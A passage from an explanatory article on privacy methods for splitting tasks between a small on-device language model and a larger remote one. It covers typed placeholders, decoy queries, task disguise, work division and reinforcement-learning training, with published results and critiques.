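Another user pasted a short message to Frank about a price that had dropped from 2.00 to 1.75. The local model asked the remote model for a scenario in which a negotiation changes an agreed price, and the remote model made up a story about two companies. The final answer discussed those companies as if someone in the conversation had mentioned them. The improved instructions for the second step may have contributed, because they told the local model to "surprise the user with insightful perspectives".

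An eight-billion-parameter model can probably reword a short email without help, and nearly everything it would send to a larger model is private. A deferral rule could have kept both of these requests on the device, but PAPILLON has no such rule and always consults the larger model.

### Placeholders

Blacking out details cost GPT-4o-mini 11 points, partly because every gap looks the same. If the tenant's letter mentions "[REDACTED]" five times, the remote model can't tell the landlord from the employer. A *typed placeholder* keeps this information by replacing each detail with a label for its kind and a number. *LLM-Redactor* does this in four steps:

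1. Search the request for private details with fixed patterns and Presidio.
2. Replace each detail with a label such as PERSON_1, and always use the same label for the same detail.
3. Keep a table of labels and details in the device's memory, and send only the labelled text.
4. Look for the labels in the reply and put the details back.

The last step fails if the remote model changes a label, such as by replacing PERSON_1 with "the first person". *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a detail only if its label is in the private table and passes further checks on the device. It leaves altered or invented labels as they are. The tenant might then find a stray label in her letter, but that is easier to notice than her own name in place of the landlord's.

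The remote model also can't add up amounts of money it can't see, but it can write a program that does. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) tested this on two kinds of scheduling problem. The model saw only labels for the people, times and places, and the program it wrote received the real values when it ran. Accuracy didn't fall, and for GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, it rose from 66% to 82% on planning meetings. Part of that gain came because the model could no longer work out an answer itself and copy it into the program, as it often did when it could see the values. The experiment wasn't about privacy, and it used only problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure. But a phone could use the same method by running the remote model's program on its own private values.

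An AI agent that edits files may stop working if a file path is replaced with a typed placeholder such as PATH_1, because other programs need something that looks like a path. *SlotGuard* (2026) therefore replaces private details with invented values in the same format. In a small test, agents succeeded 16.7% of the time with blanked-out details, 66.7% with typed placeholders and 83.3% with SlotGuard. All three figures are multiples of one sixth, so the test may have included very few tasks.

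Typed placeholders also let through 23.5% of the passwords and similar credentials that the researchers planted. Some credentials appeared in pieces or inside other text, and a reader could reassemble them. Invented values alone let through just as many. The full version of SlotGuard, which also tracks which pieces belong together, let through none of the 852 planted credentials, but it has not yet been tested on real private data in realistic conditions.

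Placeholders don't protect details that the software fails to recognise as private. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (Hu, Yu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a 67-year-old who had a stent fitted at a named hospital three months ago, takes aspirin and wants advice on exercise. Together, these details could identify the patient without a name, but removing them all would leave nothing to base the advice on.

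Their system tests each rewritten text on the device before sending it. A local model tries to recover the private details from the text and checks whether the text still contains what the task needs. If the text fails either check, the system rewrites it and tries again, and it refers cases it can't solve to a person. On a mixed set of cases, it released 67.5% automatically with no measured leakage. On a harder set, in which the task depended on all the private details, repeated rewriting only cut the leakage score from 0.457 to 0.304. Hu and colleagues warn that such a test can prove that a text leaks but not that it is safe, since another reader may recover what the local model couldn't.

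### The task can be private too

Suppose a regional health authority has to share scarce medical supplies among its hospitals during an outbreak. Its local model replaces the hospitals' names, their needs and the stock levels with placeholders, then sends the larger model a question about how to divide limited supplies so that shortages do the least harm. The larger model's operator sees no names or numbers, but it can tell that hospitals are running short and may guess why.

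Wang and colleagues, who give this example, call what the user is trying to do the *task intent* and divide it into two parts. The *context* is the real-world setting, here hospitals and medical supplies. The *operation* is the calculation or decision, here dividing a limited stock according to priority. Either part can be private. A company that asks how to restructure its debts reveals that it may be short of cash, even if it hides every figure. Similarly, the tenant's letter reveals that someone is behind with the rent, even if all five placeholders work perfectly.

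### Hiding the question among decoys

A local model can send the real question along with several invented ones, called *decoys*, and ignore the replies to the decoys. *SharedRequest* (2026) describes a simple version in which the decoys repeat the question with other plausible private details. The remote model still receives the real question, so its answer is as accurate as it would be without protection.

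This makes decoys one of the few rewriting methods that could help the patient. His phone could ask about combining the new medicine with each of ten drugs, only one of which he takes. If the operator considers all ten equally likely, it has a one-in-ten chance of picking the right one. But if his earlier questions make his HIV drug nine times as likely as each of the others, the chance rises to 9 / (9 + 9), or 50%. The phone should also use the same decoys every time he asks, because if they change, his own drug will be the only one that keeps appearing. Decoys may also link him to illnesses he doesn't have in the operator's records.

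Sending nine decoys along with the real question costs about ten times as much as sending the question alone. *SharedRequest* also notes that when a question contains several private details, believable combinations of them take a lot of work to produce. If the patient's question also mentions kidney disease, each decoy needs a drug and an illness that could belong to the same person.

The decoys also have to sound real. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) presents PrivShield, a decoy system for smart homes that uses a small model to write the decoys. An attacker can then find the real request by looking for the one a person wrote. More decoys and stronger local models both made this harder, but they meant longer delays or required a more powerful device. Having the local model reword the real request in the decoys' style should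 also help.

A single decoy gives limited protection. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tested whether an observer could reconstruct a user's request from the websites a research program visits. Running one decoy alongside each request lowered a language model's rating of the reconstruction by 0.23 and the reconstruction's similarity in meaning to the request by 0.10, so the observer could often still learn something about the request.

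### Turning the task into a different one

In PriCon, the system that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, the local model turns the real task into a different one with the same mathematical structure. It sends only this substitute to the remote model, which returns a method for solving it, and the local model translates that method back to the real task.

To hide only the context, the local model first removes the medical terms. Hospitals become "demand groups" and supplies become "resource types". The resulting request is odd and abstract, and it still contains clues, so the local model then gives it a new setting. The demand groups become jobs in a data centre that trains AI models, and the resources become GPUs, the processors used for that training. The remote model explains how to share GPUs among jobs, and the local model uses the same procedure to share supplies among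 hospitals.

The operation is still visible, since sharing out GPUs is as much an allocation problem as sharing out medicines. To hide that too, PriCon looks for a different kind of problem with the same solution. Take one type of supply and let hospital h need d_h units, have priority w_h and receive x_h units. With a stock of B units, the authority wants to

minimise Σ w_h × harm(d_h − x_h), with Σ x_h ≤ B

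where each x_h is a whole number from 0 to d_h. Wang and colleagues turn this into a search for the cheapest route through a network. Each stage of the route corresponds to a hospital, and each point records how many units the authority has given out so far. Moving from one point to the next gives some units to a hospital, and the cost of the move is the harm from that hospital's remaining shortage.

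In their example, three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units, have priorities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and share a stock of 10. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the shortage. The cheapest route is then:

| Hospital | Units given out so far | Received | Shortage | Cost of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 × 2² = 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 → 8 | 2 | 3 | 0.3 × 3² = 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 → 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 × 5² = 5.0 |

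The total is 9.7, and every other way of sharing the ten units gives a higher total. For example, moving one unit from the second hospital to the third raises the total to 10.0.

The remote model receives none of these numbers, only a request for the cheapest route through several communication networks. It replies with a standard method that goes through the network stage by stage, records the cheapest way to reach each point, and then traces the best route back from the end. The local model runs this method on the real figures and reads the hospitals' shares (6, 2 and 2) from the steps of the route.

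Before sending anything, PriCon checks locally whether the disguised task exposes private values, whether a reader could guess the real task, and whether the local model can translate a solution back. If the local model later gets stuck, it must phrase its follow-up question in terms of the disguised task, and that question goes through the same checks. PriCon can also store successful disguises and reuse them for tasks with a similar structure. Reusing them cut the number of exchanges to about a fifth for some demanding tasks.

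Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, ten from each of ten types, including logic puzzles, budgeting and programming. PriCon started every task without stored disguises. The remote model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also acted as the attacker, reading the whole transcript and trying to name the real context and operation. The table shows how often the attacker's first guess was right, with ranges covering three local models.

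| Method | Context guessed | Operation guessed | Exchanges per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task sent | 94–98% | 95–99% | 1 |
| Private values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 1 |
| 5 decoys | 9–10% | 26–30% | 7.8–9.0 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 35.9–39.8 |
| PriCon, context hidden | 0% | 31–59% | 5.6–7.1 |
| PriCon, both hidden | 0% | 0% | 6.6–7.2 |

Removing private values did almost nothing to hide the task. With 20 decoys, an attacker identified the context about as often as by picking one of the 21 requests at random, but identified the operation far more often. With one local model, increasing the number of decoys from 5 to 20 didn't make the operation any harder to guess. PriCon hid both the context and the operation with a fifth as many exchanges as the 20-decoy method, but used roughly four to five times as many tokens as sending the original task.

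### How much the 0% result means

A rate of 0% on 100 tasks doesn't rule out occasional failures. An attacker that could guess one task in 33 would still have about a 5% chance of missing all 100. The tasks also came in groups of ten similar ones, so they provide less evidence than 100 unrelated tasks would.

The "small" models are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash as the local models. GPT-4o-mini runs only on servers that OpenAI controls or authorises, so using it would send the private task to an outside company. None of the three is small enough for a phone. Nano-2 sometimes wrote nonsense when it only had to change names and prices, and PriCon requires much more, since the local model has to find a different mathematical problem and be able to translate its solution back.

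The experiment also couldn't show whether disguising a task makes the help worse, because every method, including the one that sent the original task, got 100% of the subtasks right with every local model. The help clearly mattered, since Wang and colleagues had kept only tasks that all three local models failed alone. But disguising a task could still have made the help slightly worse without lowering the scores, and that loss may matter more on real tasks.

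One of their examples also raises doubts about the scoring. It is a logic puzzle about five people with different floors, pets and jobs, and it asks which pet the engineer keeps. The only clue that mentions the engineer is that Chen is neither the engineer nor the accountant. In any arrangement that fits the clues, the engineer and the accountant can therefore swap jobs, which gives the engineer a different pet, so the question has no single right answer. If the benchmark contains puzzles like this one, its 100% scores depend on what the researchers accepted as correct.

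PriCon disguises this puzzle as planning a menu on a board of cards. Each card is a stage of preparation, and the board leaves out every combination that breaks a rule. To build the board, the local side must work out which arrangements of people, pets and jobs the clues allow. That is most of the work of solving the puzzle, so it isn't clear what the remote model adds.

The only attacker in these results was the remote model. A stronger attacker would know how PriCon works and would suspect that a task about a menu on a board of cards was a disguise. It could look for real tasks with the same structure, or train on pairs of real and disguised tasks. The matching test that Hartmann and colleagues devised would be a useful check, because PriCon has to preserve enough structure to translate the solution back, and in their maths problems, structure gave the swapped questions away. An attacker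 with one real task and 100 disguised ones might do much better than one that has to name the task without a real one to compare.

Wang and colleagues limit PriCon to tasks whose context can be separated from the calculation. They exclude questions that depend on knowledge about the context itself, such as the effects of a particular medication. The patient can't learn whether his two drugs are safe together from an answer about GPUs or communication networks. For such questions, they suggest a store of knowledge on the user's own device.

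## Dividing knowledge and work between the two models

A local model can also protect private details by doing part of the task itself. These tasks require general knowledge, such as how to write to a landlord about late rent, and private facts, such as the 640 euros the tenant owes. The private facts should stay on the device, and most of the general knowledge is in the remote model, but either model can plan or carry out the steps. How a system divides that work determines what the remote model's operator receives.

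### An outline from the remote model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CoGenesis*, had a remote model plan a text and a local model write it. (They are a different team from the one behind P3Defer.) The method has three steps:

1. The device sends the remote model a general instruction, such as a request for a letter from a tenant who is behind with the rent.
2. The remote model returns a *sketch*, which is an outline of the text.
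3. The local model writes the text from the instruction, the sketch and the private context, which can include the user's profile, recent activities and earlier writing.

In a second version, the two models write the text together. Each calculates probabilities for the next token, and a small third model decides how much weight, w, to give the local one:

p = w × p_local + (1 − w) × p_remote

Suppose the letter has reached "I can pay", and the local model, which has the tenant's budget, gives "80" a probability of 0.70. The remote model doesn't have the budget and gives "80" a probability of 0.02. If w is 0.9, the combined probability is 0.63 + 0.002 = 0.632, so "80" will probably be next. But the remote model needs the text so far to predict the token after that, and the text now includes the 80 euros. By the end, it has received nearly the whole letter. This version also requires both models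 to divide text into the same tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on writing tasks for invented users, and GPT-4-turbo scored the results. The table shows two small models, each with a large one for comparison. GPT-4-turbo wrote all the sketches.

| System | StableLM (1.6 billion parameters), compared with GPT-4-turbo | Qwen (1.8 billion), compared with Qwen (72 billion) |
|---|---|---|
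| Large model with the private context | 8.85 | 8.38 |
| Large model without it | 6.10 | 3.70 |
| Small model, untrained | 6.88 | 5.78 |
| Small model, trained for the task | 8.30 | 7.44 |
| Trained small model with a sketch | 8.48 | 7.80 |
| Trained small model writing jointly with the large one | – | 8.12 |

Training the small model raised its score by 1.42 points in one case and 1.66 in the other, while the sketch added only 0.18 and 0.36. GPT-4 also generated the training data, so a judge from the same family may have favoured the trained models' style. When people compared the sketch version with the trained Qwen model alone, they preferred the sketch version in 27 cases and the model alone in 20, with three ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Joint writing did better, with 32 wins, 13 losses and five ties.

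Most of the benefit of joint writing came early in the text. When the remote model helped with only the first 32 tokens, the Qwen score was 7.94, about three-quarters of the gain from 7.44 to 8.12, although the texts usually ran to more than 500 tokens. A phone could therefore stop the joint writing before the private details if they came late in the text, but the tenant's letter begins with her landlord's name.

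Each request in the dataset was also already divided into a general part and a personal part. A real user writes one message that mixes the two, so the local model has to separate them before it can get a sketch.

### Small jobs over long documents

A sketch is little help when the task is to find and combine facts in a long private document. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) studied this task using financial reports, medical records and scientific papers. The local model had the document, and the remote model, GPT-4o, had only the question.

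In the first design, the two models chatted freely until GPT-4o could answer. This made little use of the remote model, but the local model struggled with long texts and with instructions that had several parts. In a separate test on a three-billion-parameter model, splitting such instructions into single requests raised performance by 56 points.

Their main system, MinionS, therefore gives the local model many small jobs:

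1. The remote model reads the question and writes a short program, without seeing the document.
2. The device runs the program, which cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as finding the total revenue for 2015.
3. The local model does these jobs in parallel. For each one, it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or says that the piece doesn't contain the answer.
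4. The device discards the empty results and sends the rest to the remote model.
5. The remote model gives a final answer or writes a new set of jobs.

| System | Accuracy | Remote cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole document | 72.4% | 23.3 cents |
| Local model, 8 billion parameters, alone | 44.4% | 0 |
| Free chat, same local model | 63.0% | 0.8 cents |
| MinionS, same local model | 70.9% | 4.2 cents |
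| Local model, 3 billion parameters, alone | 21.3% | 0 |
| MinionS, same local model | 66.2% | 5.2 cents |

With the larger local model, MinionS reached 98% of GPT-4o's accuracy for 18% of the cost. These costs exclude the user's hardware and electricity.

Narayan and colleagues built MinionS to save money and state that they don't address privacy. The document stays on the device, but the remote model receives the question and the facts that answer it, both unchanged. If the patient's phone used MinionS on his medical records, one job might be to list his current medicines. The local model would return the name of his HIV drug, with a citation to the record. The fourth step filters out irrelevant material, so the remote model may receive the most revealing part of the document.

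Some ways of improving accuracy also send more text to the remote model. Cutting documents into five-page pieces instead of 100-page ones raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but the remote model had to read 2.4 times as much. A system designed for privacy could check each result before sending it, but it would often have to hold back facts that the remote model needs to answer. It could avoid this if the remote model explained how to combine the facts without receiving them.

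### A procedure instead of an answer

In *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) answer questions about financial documents by having the remote model write a program for a disguised version of the question. The device then runs that program on the real numbers.

In their example, an airline spent $9,896 million on fuel in 2018, which was 23.6% of its operating expenses, and the question asks for the total. The system works as follows:

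1. The device selects the relevant passages from the document.
2. A local model changes the topic but leaves the numbers alone. Fuel expenses become advertising revenue, and operating expenses become company revenue.
3. An ordinary program replaces the numbers and keeps a private table of the changes. Here 9,896 becomes 19,470, 23.6% becomes 35%, and 2018 becomes 2006.
4. The remote model, GPT-4o, receives the disguised passage and question, and returns a short program.
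5. The device puts the real numbers back into that program and runs it.

The important line of the program is

total = advertising revenue / (percentage / 100)

With the false numbers, this gives about 55,629, which is useless to the airline. An ordinary program then swaps in the real numbers and gets 9,896 / 0.236 = 41,932.2, or about $41.9 billion. The remote model has supplied the method without receiving either real figure. PriCon also maps a method back to the original task, but it uses the local model for this step instead of an ordinary program.

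The system keeps most replacement numbers in the same order of magnitude as the originals and shifts related years by the same amount, so that a question about the change between two years still makes sense. It leaves the numbers 28 to 31 unchanged when they mark the end of a month.

The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. Scores are percentages of GPT-4o's score, which was 73.7%. Leakage is the share of requests in which GPT-4o-mini found information from the original.

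| Method | Score | Requests with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, one answer | 54.0% | 0% |
| Local model alone, most common of seven answers | 68.6% | 0% |
| Remote model gives a general hint | 55.3% | 50.5% |
| Remote model solves a similar example | 55.5% | 20.0% |
| Full method | 90.1% | 5.9% |
| Full method, but the local model applies the solution | 65.0% | 5.9% |
| Full method, but with an untrained rewriter | 42.2% | 15.1% |

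The full method answered about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with about 51% when the local model took the most common of its own seven answers. Taking the most common answer revealed nothing to the larger model, yet it did better than both the hint and the similar example. With Phi-3-mini, a slightly larger local model, the full method's advantage over taking the most common answer shrank to between five and six percentage points.

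Zhang and colleagues also examined 30 wrong answers from a harder set of questions. GPT-4o's mistakes caused ten, and faulty or ambiguous test questions caused seven. The local side caused the other 13 by selecting the wrong passages in six cases, rewriting the question badly in five and swapping numbers incorrectly in two. Running the program on the restored numbers caused none of the errors, but the device still needs to check a program it receives from outside before running it on private data.

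The judge in the leakage test had instructions to ignore sentence structure and table formats, which the disguise leaves largely intact. GPT-4o could still infer that the task was to work out a total from one part and its percentage. Someone with a copy of the airline's report might also match it to the disguised passage, as the remote side did with the maths problems that Hartmann and colleagues disguised.

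### Charts and recordings

A question about a chart or a recorded meeting raises the same problem, but some remote services accept only images or sound. *RECAST* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) extends the financial method to these services. Local models turn the chart or recording into text, change its topic and replace most of its numbers. The system then builds a new chart or spoken passage from the disguised text and sends it to the remote model, which returns a program for the device to run on the original values.

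On 4,000 questions, half about charts and half about speech, RECAST answered 75.1% correctly, compared with 81.25% for the same remote model given the original charts and recordings. A judge model found leakage in 7.95% of the requests sent to that remote model. This figure doesn't cover what other remote services receive when they help to draw and check the charts and produce the speech. Those services are meant to get only disguised content, but anything the local model fails to disguise reaches them too.

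The benefit was much smaller for charts than for speech. RECAST scored 70.2% on charts, while the local model that read the charts scored 62.8% when it answered the questions itself. On speech, RECAST scored 80.0% and the best local model tested scored 46.3%, but that model had to work directly from the recording. A fairer comparison would give a local model the transcript that RECAST already makes on the device.

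RECAST also shows how false numbers can lead to the wrong method. It keeps numbers of similar size in order, but doesn't preserve the differences or ratios between them. Suppose a chart shows sales of 400, 450 and 480 in three successive years, and the user asks for the larger of the two annual increases. The correct answer is 50. The disguised chart might show 610, 640 and 790, where the second increase is larger. If the remote model relies on those values and writes a program that subtracts the second value from the third, the device will run it on the real values and get 480 − 450 = 30. If the program instead calculates both increases and picks the larger, the device will get 50. The remote model therefore has to leave every decision that depends on the real values to the program.

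### Who decides what is confidential

In September 2026 Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released a product that divides tasks between the cloud and a user's Mac. According to *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026), a large model in the cloud receives the request, breaks it into parts and decides where each should run. It keeps web research and difficult reasoning in the cloud and hands work on private files to a smaller model on the Mac. In one company demonstration, the smaller model updated a lawyer's draft from confidential case files on the Mac while the cloud model looked for public case law.

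Both software and people help determine what is confidential. The cloud model selects which parts of the task to hand over. On the Mac, a classifier called the Privacy Gate searches outgoing text for personal information, and if it finds any, the user chooses whether to share it or keep that part of the work local. Users can also review the files the system proposes to keep on the Mac before the work begins, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI*. An employer can set one policy for the whole organisation and inspect a record of what leaves each device. This gives people more control than the original plan suggested. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* had described a system that would divide the work automatically.

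The cloud model plans from the user's prompt, so the prompt can reveal a secret before any private file is opened. Suppose the lawyer asks for a brief on her client's planned takeover of its main supplier. The request contains no name, address or account number, but the takeover is confidential. The model card for the classifier, Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, lists nine categories of sensitive information, including names, dates, account numbers and secrets. The classifier also scores the sensitivity of the conversation as a whole, which might flag the request. If it doesn't, the lawyer has to notice the problem herself.

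The results of local work can be confidential too. In another demonstration, the owner of a pottery shop asked for an analysis that combined her revenue and customer interviews with competitors' public prices. The cloud model would need at least a summary of her private figures to do this, but leaving it to the smaller model on the Mac may give that model the hardest part of the task. Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac engineering, told reporters that none of the tokens from the local part go to the cloud. That would rule out sending such a summary unless the user agreed to share it in a further step.

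These are the company's own descriptions and demonstrations, which can't show how often the classifier misses something. In its launch coverage, MacStories called the system a big step forward if it works as advertised, but its reviewer hadn't tried it. An independent test could plant invented secrets in prompts and files, record everything that leaves the Mac, and count how many of the secrets get through. It should include secrets that fit none of the nine categories, and check the results of local work as well as the original files.

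### When a task can be divided

A task divides well when the method doesn't depend on the private facts. The local model sends a description to the remote model, which returns a procedure, and the device applies that procedure to the private facts. This works if the same procedure gives the right answer for any facts that fit the description. For example, dividing an expense by its share of total expenses gives the total for any airline, and an outline for a letter about late rent works for most tenants.

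Sometimes the method depends on a private fact that has only a few possible values. The man who asked about sick pay may have different rights depending on whether he is an employee or self-employed, and on how long he has been in his job. The remote model can explain the rules for each case, and the local model can then find the one that applies to him. This doesn't require revealing his contract, as long as the local model can read it correctly.

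A vaguer description reveals less about the patient, but f then has to cover more cases, and this becomes impractical when there are too many. If the patient's phone withholds the name of his drug, his kidney function and his age, f has to cover every combination. With 300 possible drugs, four levels of kidney function and three age groups, that makes 3,600 cases. A remote model is likely to make more mistakes in a table of that size than in an answer about one case. The patient would do better with a store of drug knowledge on his phone, as Wang and colleagues suggest for such questions.

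CoGenesis shows how much the value of private context varies between tasks. When GPT-4-turbo lost access to the private context, its score fell by 3.21 points on emails but by only 0.22 on abstracts of academic papers. Five of the six large models tested lost less on abstracts than on emails. An email depends heavily on the history between two people, while much of an abstract follows a standard pattern.

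Even when a task divides perfectly, the request for help reveals the purpose of the task unless the local model disguises it. If neither dividing the task nor disguising its purpose is acceptable, the user can do without the remote model or use protected cloud hardware, such as the Google service announced in *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025).

### What the local model still has to do

The local model still has to be capable when the two models divide a task. It must recognise that it lacks something, describe what it lacks without revealing private facts, and apply the larger model's general advice to a particular case.

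Recognising a gap can be hard when the user hasn't pointed to it. If the patient asks his phone for a daily schedule for his medicines, the local model should recognise that they may be unsafe to take together, but a weak model may just write the schedule. CoGenesis and MinionS don't test this ability, because both always use the remote model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried a version that consulted GPT-4o only when the local model's seven answers disagreed too much, but that rule, like semantic entropy, misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

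Small models can learn to disguise a problem, but they do it badly without training. In the financial experiment, the untrained rewriter changed numbers it should have kept and broke the logic of the questions, so the score fell to 42.2%, below the 54.0% the local model reached alone. Training on 5,762 examples from GPT-4o fixed most of these errors. In RECAST, training a four-billion-parameter rewriter cut leakage from 39.75% to 7.95% and raised accuracy from 68.7% to 75.1%. The large models produced the training examples from public datasets, so the training didn't require private data.

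Applying the advice may be the hardest part. In the financial experiment, the score fell from 90.1% to 65.0% when the local model had to adapt the remote model's solution itself, even though it had the same information. Ordinary software can do this step when the advice is a program and the private facts are numbers, but not in the tenant's case. If a sketch suggests offering a monthly sum she can afford, the local model has to work out from her reduced wages whether that is 80 euros, which would clear the debt in eight months, or only 40. More advice doesn't necessarily help. In CoGenesis, small models generally did worse with a complete draft from the remote model than with a sketch.

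Some tasks can't be divided in advance because the next step depends on what the local model finds. When it repairs private code, for example, a change the remote model suggests may cause a new error. The local model then has to decide whether to ask again, and how to describe the error without revealing the code.

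## Training the small model to ask over several turns

Small models that haven't been trained to ask for help are bad at deciding when to consult a larger one. In a pilot study for *Learning to Ask*, small models could consult an adviser while working on maths and programming problems. They often asked less frequently as the problems got harder. On the problems where they did ask, the advice often lowered their accuracy. The adviser saw only the question, and many questions left out information it needed.

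When each step depends on the result of the last, as in repairing private code, a developer can't write a rule for every case. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such rules. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each finished attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model learns whatever raises the score, so the way attempts are scored affects both how often it asks and what it reveals.

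### Rewarding a good question

In April 2026, Zeng and colleagues trained local models in this way on factual questions. The local model works in a loop:

1. It reasons on the device about what it knows and what it lacks.
2. It either gives its final answer or sends a message to the remote model.
3. If it sent a message, it reads the reply and returns to the first step.

The remote model never sees the user's request. It is instructed to provide information if the local model's message is clear enough, and otherwise to state what context is missing. The local model can send any number of messages.

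The reward gives credit for a correct final answer and subtracts for vague requests, leaks, and asking when the local model could have answered alone. One example in the study involves the home country of the director of *Titanic*. The wordings below are invented and assume a user whose sister is moving to that country.

| Message | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Which country does the director of *Titanic* come from? | No penalty, if the local model didn't know |
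| Which country does he come from? | Penalty for vagueness, because the remote model can't tell who "he" is |
| My sister is moving to the country that the director of *Titanic* comes from. Which is it? | Penalty for a leak |
| Any of these, from a model that could have answered alone | Penalty for asking unnecessarily |

The remote model was Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over six sets of questions. The training used only two of these sets.

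| Local model | Alone, untrained | Trained, with the remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 43.1% |

Qwen3-235B alone scored 42.5% when it saw the whole request and reasoned step by step, slightly less than Qwen3-8B scored with its help. PAPILLON reached 33.2% with the same two models. The skill carried over when Zeng and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B with the stronger Qwen3-Max, and Qwen3-8B rose to 46.0% without further training.

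Some of these gains probably don't come from asking. Exact match rejects a correct answer in the wrong form, and the local models, unlike the remote model, had trained on about 120,000 questions of this kind. The table also compares a trained model that can ask with an untrained one that can't. A fairer baseline would be a local model that had the same training but couldn't consult the remote model.

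*PrivMeSA*, the hospital system, includes that baseline. Its local model, Gemma 4 12B, predicts a patient's diagnosis, whether the hospital will admit the patient, and whether the stay will include a procedure.

| System | Average accuracy | Accuracy on diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, untrained | 48.5% | 20.8% |
| Local model alone, trained | 56.2% | 30.5% |
| Trained local model with remote specialists | 59.2% | 38.0% |
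| Remote model with the full record | 62.3% | 43.0% |

Training without any consultation produced 7.7 of the 10.7 points of improvement in average accuracy, and it revealed nothing to anyone. The specialists helped much more with diagnosis, which depends most on medical knowledge that the local model lacks. Training alone may also explain a good part of the rise from 25.8% to 43.1% on the factual questions, though the remote model's share of the gain is probably larger there because those questions require facts that a small model may not have stored.

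### Asking too often and too seldom

The trained models still asked a lot. Sending every request once would mean one exchange per question, and Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.85. Zeng and colleagues also scored how well each model chose its moments. They counted a question as easy if the local model could answer it unaided, and as hard if it couldn't. Then

score = (share of easy questions it kept + share of hard questions it asked about) / 2

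A model that always asks or never asks scores 0.5, and one that always chooses correctly whether to ask scores 1. Qwen3-8B scored at most about 0.61. It asked less often about easy questions than about hard ones, but it was far from asking only when it needed to.

Stronger local models consulted the larger model less often. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.14 more exchanges per question than Qwen3-8B, and both Llama models consulted it on many questions they could have answered themselves. Zeng and colleagues think the training made these models under-confident. Consulting the larger model rarely hurts the final answer, so a local model that does so early gets few chances to learn which questions it can answer alone.

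By contrast, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, rarely managed to write a message in the required format, and the few it sent were often incoherent and brought back nothing useful. Since asking never earned a reward, training didn't reinforce it. By the end of training, the model was about as accurate as it had been alone and seldom asked for help, even with questions it couldn't answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest first training such a model to imitate examples of well-formed requests.

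The penalty for unnecessary questions gives some control over how often the small model consults the larger one. With the penalty weighted at 0.8, Qwen3-4B made 0.43 fewer exchanges per test question than with no penalty, and its score fell by 3.3 points. That is about one right answer lost for every 13 exchanges avoided. A user who cares about each disclosure might accept that rate, though the average doesn't show which exchanges the model gave up.

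*Learning to Ask* trains the small model to decide when to ask separately from training it to write good questions. The model first tries each training problem 16 times without help. If it succeeds 12 times or fewer, the problem is labelled as needing the adviser. The model then earns a reward for asking about the labelled problems and for not asking about the others. Learning both skills together would be circular, because the value of asking depends on how good the question is, but the model can't practise writing questions until it has learned to ask. The cut-off of 12 is generous, since it rewards asking about problems that the model solves three times in four. If each question exposed private data, a much lower cut-off would make more sense.

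A second small model then learns to write the questions. Its reward is 1 if the question is complete enough to answer, the reply stays within a length limit, and the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. In the last stage, the first model trains with the complete system. Up to the moment it asks, its reward still depends mainly on whether it was right to ask, because rewarding only correct answers would have pushed it towards asking every time.

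None of these three scores measures privacy, and rewarding completeness works against it, because the surest way to make a question complete is to add context. For the patient, that could mean his kidney disease, his age and the name of his HIV drug. A penalty for vagueness also encourages the model to add context. If the reward combines this penalty with one for leaks, the two conflict, and their relative weights determine how much the model reveals.

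A privacy reward can also teach a model to protect privacy by silence. *PrivMeSA* prevents this in its training. Its reward for a case is

accuracy + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

Discretion is the share of planted personal details that the model withheld, and anonymity is higher when more patients fit what it sent. A silent attempt would by default get full marks on both, for a weighted total of 0.9. The designers instead gave it fixed scores of 0.9 and 0.65, for a weighted total of 0.45 + 0.26 = 0.71, close to what a careful consultation gets. The difference of 0.19 is equivalent to 19 points of accuracy.

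The change seems to have worked. In a shorter training run, the local model consulted the larger one in 97% of cases, whether or not the reward included the privacy terms, which affected only what it sent. However, the local model also had instructions to consult about every task before submitting an answer, which partly explains the 97%.

### Whether privacy cost any accuracy

After training, Qwen3-8B leaked private information in at least one request on only 0.08% of questions, and Qwen3-4B did so on 0.26%. With PAPILLON, the same local models leaked on 24% and 33% of questions, respectively. Training without the leak penalty left the leak rate about ten percentage points higher. Once the penalty's weight passed 0.3, almost all the leaks disappeared and accuracy didn't fall. Zeng and colleagues conclude that protecting privacy doesn't inherently make answers worse.

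This result is much easier to get on the test data, PrivQA, than it would be in practice. PrivQA starts from public quiz questions, and a language model adds the private details in three steps. One of the original questions asks where Kevin's family goes in the film *Home Alone 2*, and the answer is Florida.

1. The language model invents personal facts about the things in the question and answer. Here, the user's favourite film is *Home Alone 2*, and the user's cousin lives in Florida.
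2. It restates the original fact using the personal ones: Kevin's family goes to the place where the user's cousin lives.
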